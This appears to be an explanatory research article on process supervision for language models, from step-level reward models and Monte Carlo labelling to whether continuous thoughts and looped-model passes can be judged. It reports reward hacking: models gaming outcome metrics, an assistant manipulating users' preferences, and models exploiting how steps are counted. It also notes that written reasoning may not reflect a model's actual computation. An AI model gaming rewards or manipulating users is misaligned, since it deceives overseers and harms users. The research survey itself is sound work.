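# Can process supervision work when intermediate states are not human-interpretable?

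## What is process supervision, and what does it assume about a step?

Process supervision means training or checking an AI model by judging its intermediate steps as well as its final result. Outcome supervision judges only the final result. Researchers developed process supervision on language models that solve mathematics problems, because these models can write out their reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought), and a person can mark the line where it goes wrong. Many models now do part of their work without written steps that a person could check, using intermediate states such as half-denoised images, vectors, or internal passes that produce no words. Whether process supervision can work on these states depends on which properties of a written step it needs.

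A short word problem shows the difference between outcome supervision and process supervision. A man changes his face mask two times whenever he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? In its first step, a language model correctly calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. In its second step, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12. Outcome supervision rewards the whole solution because the final answer is correct, while process supervision accepts the first step but marks the second wrong because it contains a nonsensical statement.

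### The first experiments

That solution came from a DeepMind experiment. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one step that human annotators marked wrong.

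At the outcome end of the range, the model was trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. At the process end, it was trained to imitate complete solutions written by people. Final-answer error was similar, at 23.5% for outcome training and 22.3% for process training, but trace error was 19.8% for outcome training and 11.4% for process training. The annotation was noisy, so the direction of that gap is more reliable than its size. Trace error ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% for the outcome-trained model and from 4.8% to 18.0% for the process-trained model, depending on whether one annotator or both had to object before a step counted as wrong.

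A surprising result from the same experiment bears directly on unreadable steps. The team also trained separate models to score solutions, called reward models, and one kind learned only from whether final answers were right. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Recognising a sound step was probably easier to learn than working out the answer. When the team trained the outcome-only model against this scorer instead of correctness alone, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. So a model can learn a good deal about steps from outcomes alone, at least in school arithmetic, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues expected outcomes to reveal less about steps in other domains. For instance, manipulating a user may well raise the satisfaction the user reports.

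A year later Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran the comparison on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Human labellers gave about 800,000 judgements of single steps, spread over 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder collection. They marked each step good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. From these labels the team trained a step critic, a model that scores intermediate states. (When the steps are text, the literature calls it a process reward model.)

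The step critic was tested with best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions to a problem, a scorer ranks them, and the top one counts as the answer. The critic scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. With 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. The step critic's lead grew with N, and it also did best on science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in the models' training data.

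The two scorers were trained on quite different data, so the team added a smaller, cleaner comparison in which the large critic replaced the human labellers. Process supervision did better there too. Lightman and colleagues attribute the near-tie at DeepMind to scale. They argue that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision pulls ahead as more step labels are added.

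### Labels that nobody has to read for

Hundreds of thousands of expert judgements cost a great deal, and the next development did away with the experts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer", which a computer can measure. Take a solution up to and including the step in question. Let a language model, the completer, finish it N times. Then compare each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$ and count:

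$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

This is called Monte Carlo labelling. A cruder "hard" version labels the step good if even one continuation succeeds. The team labelled around 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step.

With four continuations per step, the hard version agreed with the team's manual labels on 86% of 160 steps. Using more continuations made it less accurate, because one lucky continuation is enough to pass a bad step, but brought the soft version closer to the human labels. Labels were also clearly worse when the completer had not been trained on the problems in question. The method measures how far a particular completer gets from a particular point. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) later reported a similar level of agreement outside mathematics, with reviewers accepting 404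 of 450 labels on the reasoning behind software tests.

Small samples can make a step's score misleading. A step with a 50% chance of success will produce two or fewer successes in eight tries about one time in seven, and will then look like a poor step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticizes most methods for reducing such limited evidence to a single number, and trains a critic to report how reliable its own score is.

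The labels worked despite any noise. Reinforcement learning with the resulting critic raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% when the rewards came from an outcome-trained scorer. No one reads the steps during this procedure, because the completer only has to continue from each step and the checker tests only the answer.

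Reinforcement learning has a standard name for the quantity that Monte Carlo labelling estimates. The value of an intermediate state $s$ is the expected final reward $R$ if the model continues from there as it normally would:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$$

Advantage is how much better a step, or a whole attempt, did than a baseline expectation. For a single step, with the reward coming only at the end, the natural baseline is the value just before it:

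$$A_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

If four of eight continuations succeed from the point before a step and only two of eight succeed from the point after it, the estimated advantage is −0.25, so the step probably made success less likely.

Estimating values all along a solution is expensive, and a popular method skips it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, in which the model makes several attempts at the same prompt and each attempt's reward $r_i$ competes with the rest of the group:

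$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose one attempt in four is correct and earns a reward of 1. Its advantage is about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the remark about two days in a day is reinforced as much as the correct step before it. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this as a basic limitation of plain GRPO, along with the fact that the model learns nothing from a prompt when all attempts succeed or all fail, because every advantage is then zero.

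GRPO also has a process version, in which a step critic scores each step. Each token's credit is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. This version performed better than the outcome version in the DeepSeekMath experiments on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### Two purposes

Step labels can serve two purposes, which people had little reason to distinguish when working on school mathematics. One is credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the final result so that training strengthens what helped. The other is human approval of the method, in which people look at how the model reaches its result and decide whether they accept it.

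The two give different labels in the mask problem. Monte Carlo labelling would give the second step full marks, because the step already contains the number 12 and almost any continuation from it ends in the right answer, but a teacher would mark it wrong. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes step labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from those that record its expected contribution to the answer, and notes that a logically correct step does not always make the right answer more likely. The DeepMind annotators used both criteria, since their instructions counted a step as a major mistake if its information was incorrect or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it.

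The argument for approval as an aim in itself predates these experiments. In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, proposed that developers supervise the process and rely as little as possible on supervising outcomes. They wanted systems to split tasks into parts people understand, with each reasoning step supervised directly. They pointed out that engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go by, but expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

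They gave two reasons. First, for some of the most important tasks, such as forecasts over decades or policy decisions, nobody has outcomes to train on. Second, where an outcome measure exists, a capable enough system will end up gaming it whenever gaming is easier than doing the job. Uesato and colleagues made the second point more exact. If an assistant is rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction, it gains by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a supervisor instead rates each action without waiting to see what it leads to, the later change in preferences does not increase the assistant's reward.

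Monte Carlo labels lack this protection because they come from final results. If fooling the checker raises the final reward, the steps that lead to fooling it will score well. A critic trained on these labels scores individual steps, as in process supervision, but judges them only by their outcomes. That is fine for credit assignment, and arguably the point of it, but a high score is very little evidence that a step deserves approval.

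Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that process-based systems might lose out to outcome-based ones. Developers can almost always improve a chosen metric by training a whole system end to end, but its parts then no longer have meaning on their own. They hoped that an advanced process-based system might reject such changes to itself. One commenter under the post did not believe this, because whoever maintains the system would still be under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome.

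### What the method takes for granted

The original method, with people grading written solutions, relies on four assumptions:

- The work divides into steps.
- Each step has a meaning of its own.
- A judge can read it.
- The step really influences what follows.

Human approval assumes that the reasoning divides into steps and that each step influences the outcome, means something, and is legible to the person judging it. Credit assignment by Monte Carlo labelling assumes only that the model can be stopped and restarted between steps. It doesn't need to assume that a step has influence, because a step without influence would leave the value unchanged. It also doesn't use the step's meaning or legibility.

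Even in plain text, the assumptions hold only roughly, as the Chinese company DeepSeek found. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model, lists process reward models among the unsuccessful attempts, partly because reasoning in general does not divide into well-defined small steps. DeepSeek also struggled to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, since automatic labels could be poor and manual labeling did not scale. Using a learned process reward model in training led to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. DeepSeek still thought process reward models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but found them not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

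DeepSeek used GRPO instead, with rewards for a correct final answer and a tidy format. This training raised an early version of the model from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, a mathematics competition. But rewarding correct answers does not in itself favor legible steps, and the training also made the reasoning harder to read, with English and Chinese mixed in one chain of thought. DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

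A model can hack its reward by exploiting how its output is divided into steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training runs in which a model learned to put its entire solution into one step because the baseline calculation was biased with respect to the number of steps. Under a different scheme that summed the step rewards, the model produced more and more thinking and less of the actual solution.

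Two judges can also disagree about a step that is easy to read. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents before answering, used a second, stronger model to audit its step labels. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were all in readable prose and were judged on whether they added useful new information. The last figure is uncertain because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

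Process supervision assumes that the written steps influence the answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal computation, most of which happens in the network's activations. A reader may therefore approve reasoning that had little to do with the answer.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) traces how text step critics have developed from ranking finished solutions to steering searches and supplying rewards in training. Some now write out their checks before scoring, including the critic in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), which helped most on difficult problems. However, critics of this type tend to give overconfident scores, and after marking one step wrong they become more likely to fault the next. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to produce step labels without human annotators or reference answers.

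The strongest evidence against text step critics comes from reasoning models that have already been trained heavily with reinforcement learning. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate critics gave DeepSeek-R1 and a similar model little or no benefit, and could do worse than a majority vote. Letting the models grade their own solutions worked better, but they still accepted many wrong answers. On one competition problem, R1 passed 39 of its 64 solutions, and only 10 of those 39 were correct. *ReProbe* (2025) adds that critics take substantial compute, typically having 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and transfer poorly from one subject to another. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes them as still gameable and proposes replacing their predictions with checks that a program can run. As of late 2026, text step critics are useful for choosing among solutions, but their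 use in training is disputed.

### Four kinds of unreadable state

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, makes a picture by removing noise in steps. The partly denoised states along the way are called noisy latents. The steps are clearly separate, but an early latent looks like static, and a person can't tell from it whether the generation is going well.

Continuous thoughts are vectors that a language model takes as its next input in place of written words. The model produces them one at a time, as it does words, but a reader can't look up what they mean, and it is uncertain whether each vector corresponds to one step of reasoning.

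Looped models pass their internal state through the same layers several times before they output a word. The passes are easy to count, but each one only updates a set of numbers, and a single pass may not perform an operation that a person could describe.

A compressed plan is a short code or vector that stands for a longer course of action or reasoning. It exists before the model acts, when a supervisor would most want to object, but a person cannot tell from the code alone what the model is about to do.

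## Do continuous thoughts contain steps that can be judged one by one?

A teacher can mark a written solution line by line because each line contains a separate claim. Continuous thoughts and the passes of a looped model also come in sequence, so a supervisor could in principle score them one at a time. That makes sense only if each thought or pass does a separate part of the work, and experiments so far suggest that this is only loosely true. In arithmetic, continuous thoughts matter a great deal as a group but much less individually, and on some logic problems models do just as well without them.

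### How Coconut replaces writing with vectors

An ordinary language model turns each word of its input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that comes out at the last position is the hidden state, and a final matrix converts it into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The model then picks a word and uses that word's vector as the next input.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips the choice of a word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fed the hidden state $h_t$ straight back in:

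$$\text{ordinary: next input} = e(x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{Coconut: next input} = h_t$$

Here $e(x_{t+1})$ is the vector of the chosen word. A marker after the question switches the feedback on, and a second marker switches it off after a fixed number of vectors. The model then writes its answer as usual. This approach is appealing because most words in a written solution only keep the sentences fluent, which hidden states don't need to do.

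A language model can't do this without further training. When Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, tried it on an unprepared model, they got a string of brackets and stray syllables. But nobody has examples of correct vectors to train on, so Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and take the writing away in stages. Suppose Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and 5 loose pens, and gives 2 away. With two vectors for each written step, the training examples would change like this:

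- Stage 0: 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17, 17 − 2 = 15, answer 15.
- Stage 1: two vectors, 12 + 5 = 17, 17 − 2 = 15, answer 15.
- Stage 2: four vectors, 17 − 2 = 15, answer 15.
- Stage 3: six vectors, answer 15.

Training scores the model only on the text that remains. As Hao and colleagues point out, this encourages each vector to help predict later text, not to compress the step it replaced. The two vectors that replace 3 × 4 = 12 may hold the number 12, but they could just as well hold something useful for a later step, or little useful information.

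Coconut depends heavily on its training stages. On GSM8K word problems, the small model GPT-2 scored 34.1% with Coconut, but only 14.4% without the stages. It scored 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with direct answers.

The boundaries between written steps seem to matter as well. Özeren and Assenmacher applied the method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems when training removed whole steps, but 7.5% when training removed a fixed amount of text each time, perhaps because this cut steps off in the middle. So the vectors probably retain something from the written steps. But adding more vectors than the six used in training didn't help, and accuracy fell sharply with 64.

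### How CODI distils a written solution

CODI gets from writing to vectors in a single stage. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one network on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, it learns to write out a full solution and the answer. In the student task, it sees only the question, produces six vectors by feeding its hidden state back through a small extra network, and learns to give the answer. Training also pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". With $M$ layers, the full training loss is

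$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

By the time the teacher reaches the colon, the whole written solution has influenced its hidden states. The student has to reach similar states without the writing, so the six vectors have to provide that influence instead. GPT-2 reached 43.7% on GSM8K this way, close to the 44.1% it reached with written reasoning. Without the matching term, it reached 24.5%.

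The target comes after the last vector, so no vector has its own target. Some vectors are still partly readable. Shen and colleagues converted them into words using the model's vocabulary and looked at the five most likely words for each. For problems the model answered correctly, the expected intermediate results appeared among these words 97.1% of the time when there was one result, 83.9% when there were two and 75.0% when there were three.

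A vector that decoded to nothing meaningful usually separated one result from the next. Shen and colleagues suspect that these vectors are transitional, because a calculation may need more than one pass through the network. If so, one arithmetic step takes two vectors, and a judge scoring each vector would be scoring half a step at a time.

### Passes in looped models

A looped model does its extra work before each word. In Huginn-3.5B, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained from scratch, two opening layers encode the text as $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then updates a state that starts as random noise:

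$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, r$$

Two final layers turn the last state into word probabilities. The number of passes $r$ varied during training, with an average of 32, and the main benchmarks also use 32 passes. At that setting, the model's eight layers act like a network 132 layers deep.

Huginn's passes clearly matter as a group. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt and strict marking, it scored 0% with one pass and 34.8% with 32. The contribution of any one pass is much harder to identify, because each applies the same four layers. For many words the state settles at a fixed point, after which further passes change almost nothing. For others it drifts or goes into an orbit, and it orbited for the number 3 in a problem about a three-egg omelette.

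*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for hidden steps in these passes by decoding Huginn's states on arithmetic tasks while suppressing written reasoning. It found little evidence of a structured chain of thought, though it doesn't rule one out. Huginn also did much better on GSM8K when it could write its reasoning down.

Ouro is easier to judge pass by pass. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that run the whole stack of layers four times. After each pass, the model predicts the next word, and a small exit gate estimates the probability of stopping at that pass. The training loss weights each pass's prediction error, $\mathcal{L}^{(t)}$, by this probability and includes a term that keeps the model from always running all four passes.

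In a second phase the gate learns from a score for each pass, which is the amount by which the error fell:

$$I^{(t)} = \max\left(0,\ \mathcal{L}^{(t-1)} - \mathcal{L}^{(t)}\right)$$

The training label favours another pass if the improvement is above 0.005 and stopping if it is below. The improvement closely resembles the advantage of a written step, with prediction error in place of value. So a supervisor can score a pass in Ouro, at least on text where the next word is known. The score shows whether the prediction got better, but not how the pass improved it.

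Zhu and colleagues also report that Ouro's intermediate predictions agree with its final outputs more closely than written reasoning does, and they take this as a sign of faithfulness. This is fairly weak evidence, because each prediction is an earlier version of the same output.

### Information in a vector that the answer ignores

Someone who decodes the fourth vector in the pen problem and finds 17, the correct partial sum, might mark it as a good step even if the model didn't use it. The model still has access to the question when it writes the answer, and may have worked out 15 from there. Replacing the vector with one that decodes to 27 would test this. If the model used the partial sum, the answer should change to 25 rather than stay at 15.

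A vector can easily contain information that no later stage needs, because the network computes each vector from the whole question, and anything that follows easily from the question can leave a trace. A vector may also affect the answer in a form that no decoder picks up.

As with written reasoning, a person might approve a partial sum that the model didn't use to reach its result. Credit assignment is less prone to this mistake.

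### What happens without the vectors

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) used matched controls to test both readability and use. They trained separate versions of GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues built from statements about made-up categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus." To solve a puzzle, a model has to find a path through a graph of these statements.

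One control used Coconut's staged training but replaced its vectors with fixed, learned pause tokens, so no hidden state was fed back. Another kept the feedback but shuffled the training stages. If a pattern comes from the feedback, the pause-token model shouldn't show it.

Intermediate results of the arithmetic problems were readable at the pause tokens more often overall than in CODI's vectors. In every model, the order of the vectors also matched the order of the written steps much less well at later steps, which makes it harder to pair each vector with the written step in the same position.

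The team then removed the vectors or pause tokens and measured accuracy again:

| GPT-2 version | Logic puzzles, intact | Logic puzzles, removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

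Coconut and CODI do as well on the puzzles without their vectors as with them. On arithmetic, Coconut loses most of its accuracy without the vectors, and CODI loses more than a third. The mixed-stage model instead gets better at arithmetic without them. A plausible explanation is that its training kept returning to written solutions, so it can still write out its reasoning.

A removal test can miss a contribution, because networks often have several routes to the same answer, and if one is disabled, another can take over. So Aswal and colleagues also copied hidden states from the model's run on one question into its run on another question with a different answer. They then measured how far the output moved towards the first question's answer.

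On the puzzles, copying the vectors' states restored nothing. In arithmetic, copying the states of a single vector restored a little, while copying those of all six restored more than copying any other part of the input, in both Coconut and CODI. The vectors seem to have their influence as a group, so scoring one vector alone may miss most of it.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of the six vectors to zero in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters, and counted how often the final answer changed. The rate reached 10–20% or more for several models on GSM8K, but mostly stayed below 10% on commonsense questions. The effect varied by vector, and in several cases the middle ones mattered most, so some vectors do contribute individually to the answer.

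However, Li and colleagues found that a vector often has its main influence on a later vector rather than the next one. They changed one step and measured the effect on the answer the model would give at each later step. In Coconut, the main influence often went from an early vector straight to the last, whereas in written reasoning it mostly went from each step to the next. A teacher can usually trace a mistake in a written solution from one line to the next, but the effect of an error in a continuous thought may not show until several vectors later.

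### Why two studies of the same methods disagree

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable account of the vectors in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Coconut and CODI on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then averaged small groups of vectors, paired each group with a written step, and trained a linear map to predict the model's hidden state at the end of that step. The map raised the similarity to that hidden state by 0.61 compared with using the vectors unchanged, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The most likely word decoded from a vector matched the written step 38% of the time. Chang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are faithful, compressed records of reasoning steps.

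They then intervened on the vectors, with these effects on the final answer:

- Removing all six changed 10.7% of answers.
- Removing all but the first changed 8.7%.
- Turning an early vector towards one from a similar solved problem changed 21.5%.
- Nudging an early vector in the direction that made the correct answer likelier changed 24.1%.
- Replacing the whole sequence with one from another problem changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for the same swap with written reasoning.

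Aswal and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Model size explains part of the difference. Without its vectors, Coconut on GPT-2 lost 28 points of arithmetic accuracy, so at least 28% of its answers changed. That is nearly three times the figure for the larger models. Larger models can probably solve more of these problems straight from the question. Li and colleagues also found that stronger base models changed their answers less often.

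In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), removing the vectors had an even smaller effect, changing the predictions of fine-tuned Coconut models by at most 1.0% in every model family tested. This is close to what Aswal and colleagues found on the logic puzzles but far from their arithmetic result. So the task matters as well, but it can't explain the whole disagreement because both teams used GSM8K.

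Chang and colleagues compared their readings with an unchanged vector and with chance, which doesn't rule out that a model without the feedback would look just as readable. The vectors and the written steps come from the same question, so we should expect some similarity. The pause-token control was designed for this problem, and it suggests that readability alone is poor evidence of a reasoning step.

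The two studies' intervention results agree more closely than their conclusions do. In one study's larger models, steering a vector changed about twice as many answers as deleting all the vectors. Aswal and colleagues found something similar on the logic puzzles, where removing the vectors had no effect on Coconut but greatly amplifying their most sensitive directions changed answers. A model can respond to changes in a vector it doesn't need, so Aswal and colleagues treat a vector's influence as a matter of degree.

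The claim that the vectors carry a transferable plan looks weaker. Swapping in another problem's vectors shifted the model towards that problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. If this counts any movement in that direction, we would expect about 50% by chance.

Chang and colleagues also used such edits to raise accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The gains are small (one point on GSM8K is about 13 problems), but all three models improved on all four sets of questions. The largest gain came from nudging the vector towards the correct answer, which shows that the vector can be steered but not that the model had worked anything out there.

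### Several lines of reasoning in one vector

Unlike a line of text, a vector may not have to represent one specific step. Hao and colleagues argue that one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, which researchers call superposition. If so, the model would search a graph breadth-first, following all the branches a little way before dropping any.

The evidence comes from making Coconut switch back to words after one or two vectors and reading off the probabilities. In one puzzle, the model had to work out what kind of thing Alex is, and the statements put him in four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one vector, lempus led with a probability of 0.33. After two, the model favoured a different branch, giving 0.87 to rorpus, a category that includes every grimpus.

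The first vector is hard to label as right or wrong. All four continuations are true of Alex, so a judge who checks only for truth would pass them all. A judge who checks whether the vector favors the branch that leads to the answer might fail it because lempus ranks first, but training on that label would also weaken the grimpus branch, which the model needs.

Value works better for undecided states, because they can have an intermediate expected reward. But value is a single number, and people who wanted to approve the reasoning would need to know which branches were open and how much weight each one had.

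Continuous thoughts may not often hold several lines of reasoning at once. Any language model produces a spread of probabilities when the next word is uncertain. *The Illusion of Superposition?* gives the example of a state split between two kinds of opening bracket, which reflects uncertainty about notation rather than a second line of reasoning. The paper found superposition only in Coconut models trained from scratch, where removing the continuous-thought vectors sharply reduced performance. Superposition disappeared in models that started from ordinary pretraining.

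Aswal and colleagues also found the search pattern in their pause-token model, and mixing up the training stages reversed it even though the feedback was still there. In Hao and colleagues' earlier results, Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA and written reasoning scored 77.5%, but pause tokens with the same staged training scored 96.6%. Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on these puzzles seems to come mostly from the training schedule.

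Even without true superposition, a vector can be hard to label because the model may not have settled on an answer yet. Li and colleagues found that a model's output can favour one answer well before its internal states settle on it. If someone stops the model after the second vector, for example, and grades its answer, the remaining vectors might have changed that answer.

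## Can the final result show which hidden steps helped?

A judge can tell that a step helped without being able to read it. If attempts that pass through one hidden state usually succeed and attempts that pass through another usually fail, the first state is probably better. So we can use outcomes to assign credit to hidden steps, as long as the model could have taken different ones. But the best-known method for looped models gives every pass through the loop the same credit instead of making this comparison. Even perfect credit of this kind can only favour what the final reward already favours.

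### Three ways to derive credit

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) uses the term "core credit-assignment methods" only for methods that change how a signal from the outcome is distributed over a model's actions. None of the three common ways to do this requires anyone to read a step.

The most direct way to tell whether a hidden step helped is to continue from the resulting state many times and count the successes, as in Monte Carlo labelling. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) builds this into training. The model picks a point in its own solution to return to, writes several new endings from there, and learns from the differences in their rewards. This consistently did better than standard GRPO.

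Another way is to train a network to predict success from a partial solution. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier only on whether final answers are right, then uses its score after each step as an estimate of the chance of success. A step counts as a mistake if the score drops far enough after it. Once trained, the verifier can score steps without extra continuations.

Spreading the final reward over the steps by a fixed rule takes the least compute. GRPO does this by giving every word an equal share. This method needs no continuations or second network, but it doesn't measure anything about individual steps.

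Neither counting continuations nor predicting success can show whether a step helped if the step involves no choice. Coconut computes each continuous thought from the earlier ones without any randomness, so the state before a thought always leads to the same state after it. The chance of success is therefore the same before and after the thought, which makes the thought's advantage zero. In the problem about Ana's 3 boxes of 4 pens, one vector might hold the number 12, and the model might be unable to answer without it, but that vector would get the same credit as one that did nothing.

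The same is true of the passes in Ouro, the looped model that runs its layers four times before each word. Researchers have to compare a deterministic step with an alternative, such as deleting the vector, stopping early or adding random variation, to find out whether the step helped.

### Why policy gradients need a probability for each step

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients, which make a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple version. The model samples an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $R$. Training then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

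$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $b$ is a baseline and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gave to what it wrote. The sum has one term for each word. If the model gave a word a probability of 20% and the attempt went well, training can raise that to 21%.

A deterministic vector occurs every time, so it has no probability for training to raise or lower and adds no term to this sum. If Coconut makes eight attempts at the pen problem, all eight use identical vectors and differ only in the written answer, so GRPO can compare only the answers. Training still changes the vectors, because the gradient for each written word flows back through the vectors that came before it, but the model never tries a different vector to see whether it works better.

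The remedy is to make the vectors random. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, have the model output a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each coordinate of the next vector and draw the vector from that Gaussian distribution:

$$z_{t+1}\sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(s_t),\ \sigma^2(s_t)\big)$$

Every vector now has a probability density. For a single coordinate, the gradient of the log density with respect to the mean is $(z-\mu)/\sigma^2$.

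GRPO can update the model without anyone knowing what the value it draws represents. Suppose the mean is 0.40, the spread is 0.10 and the model draws 0.45, which makes the gradient 5. If this was the one success in a group of four, its GRPO advantage is +1.73, and the update pushes the mean towards 0.45 with a strength of about 8.7. If it was one of the three failures, the advantage is −0.58, and the update pushes the mean away from 0.45 with a strength of 2.9.

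In plain policy-gradient training, every vector in the attempt still gets the same advantage, including vectors that made no difference. Over many attempts, updates that reflect chance tend to cancel out, while variations that raise the success rate keep getting reinforced. With thousands of coordinates varying at once, this can take very many attempts.

Adding noise to the input also works for models that reason in soft tokens. A soft token is a weighted average of the vectors of several words. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise to these averages so that reinforcement learning can train the models. This avoids Coconut's staged curriculum and the heavy computation of sending gradients back through the whole chain.

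*SofT-GRPO* (2025) objects that adding Gaussian noise to a soft token almost never produces another valid one. An average of 10 to 30 word vectors lies in a thin slice of a much larger space, and random noise nearly always pushes it out. The paper therefore adds randomness differently, using Gumbel noise. With Gaussian noise, the gradient is still valid because the model actually receives the noisy vector, whose density is known. But the model may learn little from trying vectors of a kind it never normally uses. Zou and colleagues see a similar danger in their own method, so early in training they keep the vectors close to states derived from written solutions, where these are available.

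### Stopping early to measure a vector

Latent Thought Flow can also give different vectors different credit. During training, the model stops after each vector, writes an answer and gets a reward for it. The reward combines correctness with the probability of the known answer, and shrinks as the number of vectors grows.

The training objective comes from generative flow networks, which produce each result with a frequency proportional to its reward instead of always aiming for the best one. Take two neighbouring stopping points with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, stopping probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a vector $z$ between them that the model draws with density $q(z)$. Training pushes the model towards

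$$\frac{(1-p_1)\,q(z)\,p_2}{p_1}=\frac{R_2}{R_1}$$

The numerator on the left-hand side is the density for continuing through $z$ and then stopping, and the denominator is the probability of stopping immediately. If an immediate answer earns 0.2 and an answer after $z$ earns 0.8, the numerator should be four times the denominator.

An early answer is an imperfect measure because a vector can prepare for later work without yet improving the answer. In the pen problem, the number 12 doesn't help much until the model has added 5 and subtracted 2. Zou and colleagues partly address this by applying the condition to every pair of stopping points, so a high reward after the third vector also raises the density of the first two.

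A Llama model with 1 billion parameters averaged 59.7% on three sets of mathematics and data questions when trained with this method, and 47.5% when trained with GRPO. It also used 1.9 vectors per question, compared with 12.3 for GRPO. A version that applied the condition only to complete sequences reached 56.8%, so about three quarters of the gain came without any credit for intermediate stops. That share probably reflects the different way of sampling.

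Comparisons with other latent methods are less certain because Coconut scored only 20.5% on the GSM8K-based questions here, while Hao and colleagues reported 34.1% on GSM8K with the smaller GPT-2.

### RLTT and the passes of a looped model

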